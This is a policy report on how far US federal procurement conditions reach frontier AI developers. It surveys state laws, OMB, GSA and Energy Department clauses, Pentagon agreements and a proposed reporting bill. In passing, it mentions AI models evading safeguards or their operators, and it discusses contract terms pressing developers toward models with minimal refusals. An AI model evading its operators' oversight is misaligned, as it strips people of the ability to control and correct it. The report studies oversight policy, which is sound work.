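# How Many Frontier AI Developers Can Government Procurement Conditions Reach?

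## What is a procurement condition, and who counts as a frontier developer?

A procurement condition is a duty that a company accepts in order to get a government contract. Governments have long used such conditions to pursue goals well beyond the purchase itself. For example, Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Tillipman (2026) writes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into their products than to keep a separate federal line, so the rule also changed software that no agency bought.

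Federal agencies have also begun to write terms about artificial intelligence into their contracts. These contracts could include safety obligations, which are duties meant to reduce severe harm from a model, such as testing it for dangerous abilities or guarding its weights (the trained parameters that make it work) against theft. Such obligations matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There are few of them, but they differ widely in what they sell and to whom, so a clause that binds one may not apply to another.

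### Duties by contract and duties by law

A government can be a buyer of an AI developer's products, a funder of its research, or a host that lends it computing power the government owns or pays for. California took a step toward hosting with SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, which set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute (the text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation). In each role, the government has something the developer wants and can ask for something in return.

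The rest of SB 53 imposes statutory duties on anyone who trains a large enough model, including companies that don't want to do business with California. A contract clause binds only the company that signs, and it usually lapses when the agreement ends. A company that dislikes the clause can decline the contract.

The penalties also differ. Under New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. An agency enforcing a contract can terminate it or withhold payment. A contractor that falsely certifies compliance also risks a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid on false claims.

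Contracts are appealing partly because a statute requiring a licence to publish an AI model might fail in American courts as a restriction on speech. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and a developer could argue that model weights, or the text a model produces, deserve the same protection. People who expect that argument to succeed favour contracts because the company has agreed to the duty and the government is acting as a customer. Contract conditions still have limits, because the unconstitutional conditions doctrine stops the government from using a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right.

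### How the agreements work

Most federal buying is done through ordinary contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main procurement rulebook. The Department of Energy, for example, recently told its contracting officers to insert a clause on "Unbiased AI Principles", which grew out of a presidential order against what the administration calls "woke" AI. Tillipman reports that the department treats compliance as material to both award and payment, and warns that a breach may end the contract. Contractors must also pass the clause on to their subcontractors at every tier, a requirement known as a flow-down. A model supplier several contracts removed from the department could therefore have to comply.

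Other transaction agreements are not subject to that regulation. Agencies authorized to use them do so mainly for research and prototypes, and the two sides negotiate many of the terms the regulation would otherwise supply. A safety obligation will generally appear only if one side proposes it and the other agrees. The Pentagon used this type of agreement for its 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

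Those deals also illustrate the difference between a contract ceiling and money obligated. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the four awards with a ceiling of $200 million each, which is the most the government may spend. The obligated sum, which the government has committed to spend, can be far smaller, and the announcement gave no figure for it. The combined ceiling of $800 million therefore probably overstates the Pentagon's leverage over these companies. A developer weighing an unwelcome condition stands to lose the committed money and whatever it hopes to earn later.

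A grant supports the recipient's own project rather than buying something for the agency's use. When the National Science Foundation funds a university team to study how to test AI models, its conditions, such as those on reporting or research ethics, come with the money. Public compute is much like a grant, except that the recipient gets machine time instead of money. New York's Empire AI consortium is a shared research computing project of this kind. The RAISE Act exempts both the consortium and academic AI research at the state's accredited universities. If New York wanted safety obligations on academic work done with the consortium's machines, the terms of access would be the obvious place to put them.

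An agency can also choose how strict a condition is. It can make the condition pass/fail, so that a bidder whose model has not gone through federal testing cannot win. Or it can give bidders a better score for testing, so that an untested bidder can still compete, but at a disadvantage. Tillipman thinks scoring is often more powerful at first, because companies adjust before anyone has announced a mandate. A scoring condition can be made stricter later. FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorizing cloud services, began as White House budget office guidance and quickly became, in practice, a requirement for selling cloud services to agencies. Congress later wrote it into statute.

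### Legal tests for a frontier developer

Legislators who want to single out frontier developers have mostly used training compute, the total number of basic calculations that go into making a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data.

California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue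 of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of any risk assessments that concern its internal use of its own models.

New York now uses the same two numbers. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment identifies large developers by California's revenue test instead of by their computing, and cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they were. The amended text, in New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), still differs from California's law. It covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at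 least partly in New York, and allows 72 hours for reporting an incident where California allows 15 days. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider. The provider can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

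A fourth test may matter most for procurement. A presidential order of June 2026 created the label "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency assigns using a classified benchmarking process. The order presents the surrounding scheme of early government access as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. Tillipman worries that agencies could make participation a condition of sale anyway. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot list the companies it would cover.

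Training compute is a public test, but it tracks capability only loosely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train (a figure it labels speculative) and that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, took 9.7 × 10^24. On Epoch's index of general capability, DeepSeek's model scores 149.7 and Grok 4 scores 147.1. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and DeepSeek had nine more months to learn from other developers. Even so, DeepSeek's model falls just under the European threshold and did about as well as a model trained with roughly fifty times as much compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, at a speculative 6.6 × 10^25 operations, would fall below the Californian threshold too. OpenAI could still be covered by the Californian law, because a developer qualifies if it has started even one training run above the threshold.

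A fixed compute threshold also becomes less selective over time. Epoch AI projects that between tens and hundreds of models will have passed 10^26 operations by 2030, many of them presumably well behind the leaders by then. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* instead uses a moving test, defining a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. California's definitions could also change over time, since its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update them.

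### A working roster

None of these tests yields a ready list of companies, so a count needs a roster with a stated rule.

The narrow list of frontier developers consists of the five labs covered by Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which describes them as the frontier of AI compute in late 2025. In descending order of estimated compute, they are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The median estimates for December 2025 range from the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips for OpenAI to 615,000 for SpaceXAI.

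The compute rule arguably favors big data centers over good models. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked labs by their models' scores in September, all five made the top seven, but two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, came in ahead of Google. On a November test of realistic office work, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1856 and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 1866. That difference is well within the margin of error, so there is a real case for promoting Moonshot. But the compute rule is more stable than a leaderboard, where places can change within weeks, and it stays close to what the statutes measure.

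The broad roster also includes developers roughly half a year behind the leaders. It adds every company with a model among the top dozen entries in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* as of November 2026. This rule adds nine companies, all Chinese. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without dealing with the developer. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January. By October, the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

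| Developer | Country | Roster | Release of its main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Narrow and broad | Closed; open weights for the smaller gpt-oss-120b |
| Google | United States | Narrow and broad | Closed; open weights for the smaller Gemma models |
| Anthropic | United States | Narrow and broad | Closed |
| Meta | United States | Narrow and broad | Closed, alongside Muse Spark Open |
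| SpaceXAI | United States | Narrow and broad | Closed |
| Alibaba | China | Broad | Mixed: closed Max models, open weights for others |
| DeepSeek | China | Broad | Open weights |
| InclusionAI | China | Broad | Open weights |
| MiniMax | China | Broad | Open weights |
| Moonshot | China | Broad | Open weights |
| StepFun | China | Broad | Open weights |
| Tencent | China | Broad | Open weights |
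| Xiaomi | China | Broad | Open weights |
| Z.ai | China | Broad | Open weights |

The broad rule misses second-rank developers that publish no weights. Microsoft's exclusion is awkward because it joined the Commerce Department's model-testing programme in May 2026, and Tillipman counts the participants among the leading closed-model frontier developers. (Meta is not one of the five companies she names there.) Nvidia also narrowly misses inclusion. It had the leading American open-weight model in October, but when Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the top ten open-weight models in April, all ten came from labs based in China. Adding both companies would raise the American share slightly, from five of fourteen to seven of sixteen.

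### Firm, model and conduct

For each developer, one has to ask whether a procurement condition reaches the firm, the model that could do the damage, and the conduct that makes damage more or less likely. A condition can reach some of these and not others, so a list of companies with federal contracts would leave most of the safety question open.

A testing clause in a federal contract can reach a developer without covering all of its models. A product-level condition covers only what the agency buys, and the developer may have a stronger model that its own staff use and no customer has seen. A firm-wide condition, which extends to the company's other models and customers, could cover that model too. With open weights, an agency may be using the model that worries people without reaching its developer, because it can run the model on its own machines without signing anything with the company.

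The conduct a clause regulates is the easiest of these to overlook. Even if the Energy Department's clause bound a frontier developer and applied to its best model, it would regulate only slant in the model's answers. A company could comply fully and still keep the weights on a poorly secured server.

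## What safety obligations do federal AI contracts actually carry?

Federal AI contracts carry very few safety obligations. Most of the current standard terms deal with political slant or the handling of government data. The few that address severe harm mostly require a company to disclose information to its customer. Stronger duties, such as reporting a theft of model weights within days, are still proposals. Pentagon contracts also include a term that works against safety obligations by stopping a developer from limiting what the military does with its model.

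An individual agreement may go further than the standard terms, particularly if it is an other transaction agreement.

### Political neutrality

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets buying policy for federal agencies. In April 2025 it issued two memos on AI, M-25-21 on how agencies use it and M-25-22 on how they buy it. Both memos give instructions to agencies rather than companies. Under M-25-22, for example, agencies are to favour American AI and keep vendors from training commercial products on government data without permission.

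President Trump's order against "woke" AI followed in July 2025, and OMB turned it into contract requirements that December. OMB's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires every new solicitation or order for a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to include two principles. "Truth-seeking" means the model's answers to factual questions are truthful and indicate any uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers do not deliberately build partisan judgments into the model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

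At minimum, the memo requires vendors to supply an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to send feedback and a model card or something similar. A model card is a developer's summary of how it trained a model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests. This is the closest the minimum requirements come to safety documentation. An agency can ask for more, including how the vendor uses red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but the red-teaming the memo refers to is for bias. One footnote lets agencies use the vendor's disclosures more broadly when they compare offers, provided the solicitation lists the relevant factors. An agency could probably use that footnote as a starting point for rewarding thorough testing for dangerous abilities.

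The memo is also weak when agencies buy models through resellers or as part of a larger software product, as they often do. OMB concedes that the information an agency can get in those cases depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate, which matters for any condition on a developer. Hickok (2026) also criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for providing only weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

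The Energy Department's clause, mentioned earlier for its flow-down, is a much more detailed version of the same policy. It comes from the department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers that took effect on May 8, 2026. The clause applies to purchases in which AI is a predominant function. The contractor must test for political and demographic bias, including with pairs of matched prompts where feasible, and check each year that the system still complies. If the contractor fails to fix a breach in the time allowed, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or record the failure in the contractor's performance history without ending the contract.

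Most of that concerns slant, but two of the clause's terms bear on safety. The contractor must give advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data or safety policies if they are reasonably likely to affect the factuality, neutrality or safety of its outputs. It must also describe, on request, the red-teaming and adversarial testing it did before deployment. The clause doesn't specify how much testing is required or which dangers it must cover, so a company could disclose that it had never checked whether its model could help someone make a pathogen and still comply.

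The department's letter separately requires each AI system to be tested for accuracy, bias, security vulnerabilities and robustness before it goes into operation. Those tests assess whether the system is fit for the department's use, which is a narrower question than whether the underlying model is dangerous.

The clause has two large exclusions. It does not apply to national security systems, which include computer systems for intelligence and military operations (M-26-04 exempts these too). It also excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories. Although the clause flows down through every tier of an office-software contract, it does not currently cover weapons laboratories. The department says applying the policy to research is complicated and promises more guidance.

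### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that many other agencies buy through, so its terms can reach more sellers than a single department's. Its AI clause, 552.239-7001, went through public drafts in March and June 2026 and took effect on October 19. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, a departure from the usual acquisition regulation that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or finishes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can choose whether to add the clause to existing contracts.

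The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was much more aggressive and would have applied to every GSA contract for AI capabilities. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft gave the government a licence to use the contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose" and banned foreign AI components. It also prohibited systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Developers use such policies to stop their models from doing work they consider dangerous, so this term would have directly required weaker safeguards.

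In June, GSA softened its draft, limiting the licence to the work described in the contract and replacing the ban on foreign components with a preference for American models. Lawyers disagreed about whether the revised draft kept the rule on refusals. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) says that GSA removed it. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, list it among the provisions that survived, but say it could not force a vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights. Will's description of the final text includes no such rule.

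The final clause is mainly about data. It applies when an agency buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and the model takes in or produces government data. Wiley's later alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), says that contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. This duty depends on a breach of the clause, such as mishandling an agency's records, so it would not necessarily cover an AI accident such as a model trying to evade its operators.

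Most of the neutrality language is gone. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make its model prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and must still supply documents about the "unbiased AI principles" if the government asks. The government can also check the model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant and that officials might use it to reject vendors whose content they disliked.

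Two provisions count as safety obligations, or come close:

- The contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints. (The same deadline applies to changes that increase bias or degrade performance.)
- The government may run automated assessments of the model for safety, among other things, and may suspend its use at any time.

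The seven-day notice is the clearest safety duty in any of the standard terms now in force, but a contractor can still weaken a model's guardrails as long as it gives notice, and a contractor whose model never had guardrails has nothing to report. The right to run assessments could be more valuable because the government chooses what to test, including "other factors" that it may add later. An agency could use this right to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the clause doesn't require any agency to do so, and an agency that found something alarming could stop using the model but couldn't stop anyone else from using it.

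### What the Pentagon asks for

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that gave his department 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to its contracts for AI services. This language lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one the developer's usage policy prohibits. The department's newer deals have similar terms. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that eight companies agreed in May to deploy their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Anthropic, which had refused to drop its restrictions, was not among them.

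Besides setting usage policies, developers train their models to refuse certain requests. An "any lawful use" term does not necessarily change that training, but a customer who has paid for every lawful use will complain when the model refuses a lawful task, which gives the developer a commercial reason to supply a version that refuses less. Defenders of the term argue that elected officials and courts, not software vendors, should decide what the armed forces may do. That argument is reasonable for targeting or surveillance, but it has much less to do with whether the developer secures its model weights or tests for dangerous abilities, and the term doesn't prevent either.

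President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 in June 2026. As Tillipman describes it, the memorandum requires defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies, including contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. Because the test is the company's conduct, a firm could in principle lose its work even if its product met every specification. The requirement serves to enforce the administration's own AI policies, and a developer that restricts military use has good reason to fear it. A government that cared about severe harm could use the same device against a developer with careless security.

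Congress has moved closer to a real security duty. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, covering risks such as tampering and theft, and to bring that framework into its procurement rules. Of the provisions Congress or the White House has adopted, this one could do the most to protect model weights. But it instructs only the department, so a developer owes nothing under section 1513 until the Pentagon writes the standards into its acquisition rules or that developer's contract.

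### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill in October 2026 that reads much more like AI safety legislation. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for large AI contractors. It would also require the secretary to issue voluntary security guidance for companies.

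Vincent sets out what the companies would have to disclose. They would describe their security measures and say who has access to their model weights and training. They would report unauthorized access, theft and sabotage, along with any past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted autonomously without being prompted. They would have to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report a material vulnerability or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding it to be material. At least every 90 days, they would also certify that everything they had submitted was still accurate and complete.

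These are safety obligations in the full sense, and much of what they cover would apply to the whole company. A company can't sensibly limit a description of who has access to its weights to the Pentagon's copy. The regular certifications could also be enforced, since a contractor that signs a false one may face a claim under the False Claims Act.

The bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. Whether a company qualifies can depend on whether "worth" means a deal's ceiling or the money obligated under it. For example, the Pentagon might obligate $5 million in the first year of an agreement with a $200 million ceiling. If the ceiling counts, the developer must start reporting as soon as the rules take effect. If only obligated money counts, the developer would need another 19 years at the same rate of spending to qualify.

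All four of the 2025 defense deals would meet a dollar threshold based on contract ceilings. If the threshold were based on obligated funds, it could be years before any of them met it. A developer could then be running its model on classified networks, with the risk of theft that involves, and owe no reports just because the Pentagon had not yet spent much.

The parties could avoid a ceiling test too, by setting the ceiling at $99 million or splitting the work between two agreements. And a developer whose model reaches the Pentagon through a cloud company might have no large agreement of its own. Congress could close most of these gaps by counting ceilings, adding a company's agreements together and including sales through intermediaries.

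Even then, the bill would mostly produce information. A company could report every 90 days that its weights were poorly protected and still comply. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made a more demanding proposal that would require AI contractors to undergo safety reviews.

### From voluntary testing to a buying requirement

The federal government already tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, but does so by agreement with the developers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some on then unreleased models.

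The executive order of June 2026 builds on this arrangement. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", the classified designation described in the previous section. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer helps choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the administration cut the period after technology executives objected. The order disclaims any preclearance regime, so officials cannot use it to block a release, even if a test result is worrying.

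Tillipman describes three routes by which procurement could make this voluntary scheme close to compulsory.

Congress could pass a law requiring agencies to buy only from developers that take part, which is how the federal accessibility rule worked. This is the most straightforward method, but it is the only one that requires a majority in both chambers.

The executive branch could write a safety obligation into buying policy. The president signs an executive order, OMB issues a memo, and agencies turn the memo into contract clauses. The neutrality rules recently followed this process. The Energy Department had a binding clause nine and a half months after the July 2025 order, and GSA had one after almost fifteen months.

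An agency can ask companies to participate and give bidders a better score if they do. A contracting officer may also weigh participation when judging whether a company is a responsible contractor, and a prime contractor can require its suppliers to participate. None of this needs a new rule, and outsiders may see little of it.

The last route seems the most likely in the near term. Agency buyers usually can't test a frontier model's cyber abilities themselves, and no official wants to have picked the model behind a major incident. The choice is easier to defend if the developer can cite a government evaluation. In March 2026, CAISI also agreed to support evaluations for USAi, GSA's platform where agencies try out and adopt AI tools, which puts the testers and the buyers in regular contact.

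This may not go far. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors (CMMC), which Tillipman cites as an example, grew out of a 2010 executive order, and industry resistance narrowed it and delayed it for years. The GSA clause also barely includes the neutrality principles that started the process. Secrecy could make frontier testing harder to dilute, because companies can't easily negotiate a threshold they haven't seen. It would also make the requirement harder to challenge, which is Tillipman's main objection.

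Even if the conversion succeeds completely and every federal supplier has to take part, those suppliers would only have to give the government early access to their models. That access is worth having, because officials could prepare for a model's abilities before criminals got hold of it. But the scheme still wouldn't require a developer to secure its weights or hold back a model that failed.

### How much of this is about severe harm?

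| Instrument | Status | Whom it binds | What it demands | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memos M-25-21 and M-25-22 | In force since April 2025 | Agencies | General rules for using and buying AI | Agency practice and government data |
| OMB memo M-26-04 | In force until December 2027 | Agencies, and LLM vendors through their contracts | Neutrality terms, model cards, use policies | Political neutrality |
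| Energy Department clause | In force since May 2026 | Contractors and all their subcontractors | Bias tests, notice of changes, red-teaming details on request | Political neutrality, with some safety disclosure |
| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | In force since October 2026, pending formal rulemaking | LLM contractors and subcontractors that handle government data | Data safeguards, seven-day notice of weaker guardrails | Government data, with some safety disclosure |
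| Pentagon AI strategy memo | Issued January 2026 | Pentagon buyers, and AI vendors through their contracts | "Any lawful use" terms | Government freedom of use |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | Issued June 2026 | Defense and intelligence agencies | Ending contracts over a pattern of conduct | Compliance with federal AI policy |
| Defense authorization act for 2026, section 1513 | Law since December 2025 | The Pentagon, and contractors once it writes the rules | Security standards for AI | Severe harm, through theft and tampering |
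| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary for developers | Developers that opt in | Up to 30 days of early access | Government access |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Proposed October 2026 | Contractors with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more | Incident reports and 90-day certifications | Severe harm |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal | Proposed May 2026 | AI contractors | Safety reviews | Severe harm |

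California's SB 53 already requires a risk framework and 15-day incident reports from large frontier developers, which is more than any contract term in force requires. So for the biggest American developers, today's federal contracts add little beyond GSA's notice about guardrails and its right to run tests. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would add much more, because it has shorter deadlines and would require companies to disclose how they protect their model weights.

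Ordinary security rules for federal contractors help a little. When a model runs on an authorized government cloud, that cloud's protections cover the model and the copy of its weights stored there. But the developer also keeps copies on its own machines, and a thief could steal the weights from there instead.

Several terms give developers a reason to loosen their safeguards. The strongest is the Pentagon's "any lawful use" language. M-26-04 only lets an agency ask which outputs a vendor's safety filters restrict and whether the vendor changed its model to comply with a foreign government's regulations, but a company competing for the contract might guess that the buyer prefers fewer filters. The vague phrase in GSA's clause could have a similar effect, because officials may disagree about whether an ethical warning added to a lawful request is a sensible precaution or unsolicited ideology.

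The GSA and Pentagon terms can apply to the same developer at the same time. If the developer builds a separate military version of its model with fewer refusals and leaves the civilian version alone, GSA's clause would probably not require any notice, because the product that GSA's customers bought has not changed.

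## Which frontier developers hold federal contracts?

In December 2026, federal agencies could buy AI from four of the five American frontier developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. The fifth, Meta, lets agencies use some of its models for free. OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI also supply the Pentagon, while Anthropic's only announced current agreement covers sales to civilian agencies.

This short list takes some work to establish. The best-known awards are other transaction agreements, which often don't appear in the government's main spending database. The civilian deals are mostly price offers that agencies can sign up to without promising to buy anything.

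### The 2025 Pentagon awards

The Pentagon, which has also called itself the War Department since 2025, announces its larger contracts in daily notices. The War Department's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists an award to OpenAI, and its *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each award is a prototype agreement with a stated value of $200 million, under which the company agreed to develop prototypes for both combat and office work.

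The Pentagon obligated only $1,999,998 to each of the four companies at the time of the award, or about 1% of the combined $800 million ceiling. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* notes that the total would reach that ceiling only if the Pentagon exercised every option in all four agreements.

HigherGov, a company that republishes federal procurement data, lists $1,999,999 as obligated to OpenAI as of March 31, 2026. That is one dollar more than nine months earlier, although OpenAI and the Pentagon had by then extended their work to classified networks. The Pentagon may be paying for that work through another agreement or a classified budget. HigherGov's entries for Anthropic and xAI show the original sum, but they date from August 2025, so they would not show any later payment.

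The length of the agreements is also unclear. The Pentagon's notices gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date for all four. However, Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement, and HigherGov lists end dates of June 2027 for OpenAI and July 2027 for Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's agreement was originally due to end in June 2026, but the two sides extended it by a year.

These records also make the Banks–Gillibrand bill's $100 million threshold harder to apply. HigherGov's entry for OpenAI lists the agreement's maximum value as $1,999,999, not $200 million. If officials used the database to decide who must report, even a test based on maximum values would miss OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

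A successful prototype can lead to a much larger deal. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, explains that the Pentagon can award follow-on production to the developer of a competitively awarded prototype without holding a new competition. The Pentagon can use either a standard contract or another agreement outside the procurement rulebook. In March 2025, the defense secretary told the department to use other transaction agreements by default for software, so the standard clauses may never apply to these companies' military work.

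### Why the awards are hard to trace

In October 2025, US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, agreed to pay OpenAI $3.5 million for what HigherGov lists as "AI platform training". That was about 75% more than the Pentagon had obligated under the well-known $200 million award. Poulson found only one earlier human-written discussion of the Cyber Command contract, a LinkedIn post by a procurement analysis company (*OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*).

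A gap in the law partly explains this. Agencies must report most of their spending to USAspending.gov, the official source of federal spending data. Arkin (2026), in *Federal Information Transparency*, told a Senate committee that GAO had found $77.5 billion in Pentagon other transaction agreements from fiscal years 2021 to 2025 missing from the site. The Pentagon had reported them all in SAM.gov, a separate contracting database.

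The 2006 law behind USAspending.gov neither lists other transaction agreements among the awards agencies must report nor excludes them. The White House budget office told GAO that it advises agencies to decide whether to report an agreement based on the type of funding it most resembles. The Treasury believes agencies should not report these agreements at all. GAO has suggested that Congress require agencies to report them.

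SAM.gov holds many of the records, but Poulson reports that people now need an account to see them. Until early 2026, anyone could search an older database anonymously. People also need to know which name an award is listed under. The Pentagon's July 2025 notice, for example, lists xAI's award under AIQ Phase LLC, so a search for "xAI" would miss it.

Some agreements go through a consortium, a group of companies and universities that a management organization runs on the government's behalf. GAO found that consortia accounted for about half of the Pentagon's obligations on prototype agreements between 2021 and 2024. For these agreements, the database may list the management organization but not the company doing the work. The four AI awards went directly to the developers, but a search by developer name could easily miss a smaller AI project run through a consortium.

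Records of subcontracts are even less reliable. In a 2023 review of two small-business research programmes, GAO estimated that about 70% of the later-stage awards had at least one subcontractor or consultant, but only 10% of the awards it examined had this information on USAspending.gov. Poulson also reports that a security researcher planted two fake $1 subawards to OpenAI in official databases to expose a weakness. A count of developers that supply the government through another firm therefore has to rely mainly on company announcements and news reports.

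### What the companies agreed to do

The best evidence of what the Pentagon agreements contain came out in September 2026, when The Intercept, a news outlet, obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes agreements that go well beyond selling software.

All four companies agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best large language models, brief officials on how the models performed and where the technology was heading, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. In return, the Pentagon could share test data and briefings on military missions and threats, which the companies could use to develop their technology. Google would also brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and run seminars on responsible AI use.

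The companies' engineers and policy experts would also join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their response to an imagined crisis. Another provision called for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the developers would predict the dangers of models they had yet to release. The reason given in the contracts is that the developers can foresee the next wave of technology and help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise".

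The risk forecasting provision comes closest to a safety obligation. A developer that expects its next model to be much better at finding software flaws could warn the Pentagon, which could then fix its own systems before the model came out. The provision also covers models the Pentagon has not bought. But nothing in the released text that The Intercept describes requires a developer to test for the danger it predicts or delay the model's release.

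Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that developers have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products. She said their forecasts so far had included little evidence and tended to stress risks that suited the companies, such as an AI arms race. She would prefer independent assessments. There is still a case for asking the developers, since they know the most about their unreleased models, but the Pentagon would need a way to check their answers.

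The other terms are less like safety obligations. Briefings on model performance could reveal a dangerous ability, but a company could fill them with benchmark scores and customer stories. The tabletop exercises prepare officials for a crisis but don't change how the developer builds or guards its models. Access to the best models mainly lets the Pentagon use them, though its staff could in principle test them too.

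It is not clear how much testing the Pentagon did before signing. When DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models for safe use, the office did not fully explain.

### Redactions and the "minimal refusal rates" clause

The government blacked out large parts of the documents, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. As the agreements grew, the Pentagon added new deliverables and redacted their descriptions. OpenAI's amended agreement of February 27, 2026, which covers classified networks, has a section headed "System Oversight" with no readable text. That section might impose a serious safety duty on OpenAI or only set administrative details such as meeting attendance.

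The released Google and xAI documents contain no oversight section, but we can conclude little from this because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements. Under the readable part of OpenAI's amendment, the company would place engineers within the military, including in combatant commands, to help staff set up and use its system.

One released document, an updated version of OpenAI's agreement, caused a dispute. It called for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security use with "minimal refusal rates". Such models would seldom refuse a military request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* also describes a separate document, signed by both parties on February 6, in which OpenAI agreed to an expanded version with the same version number.

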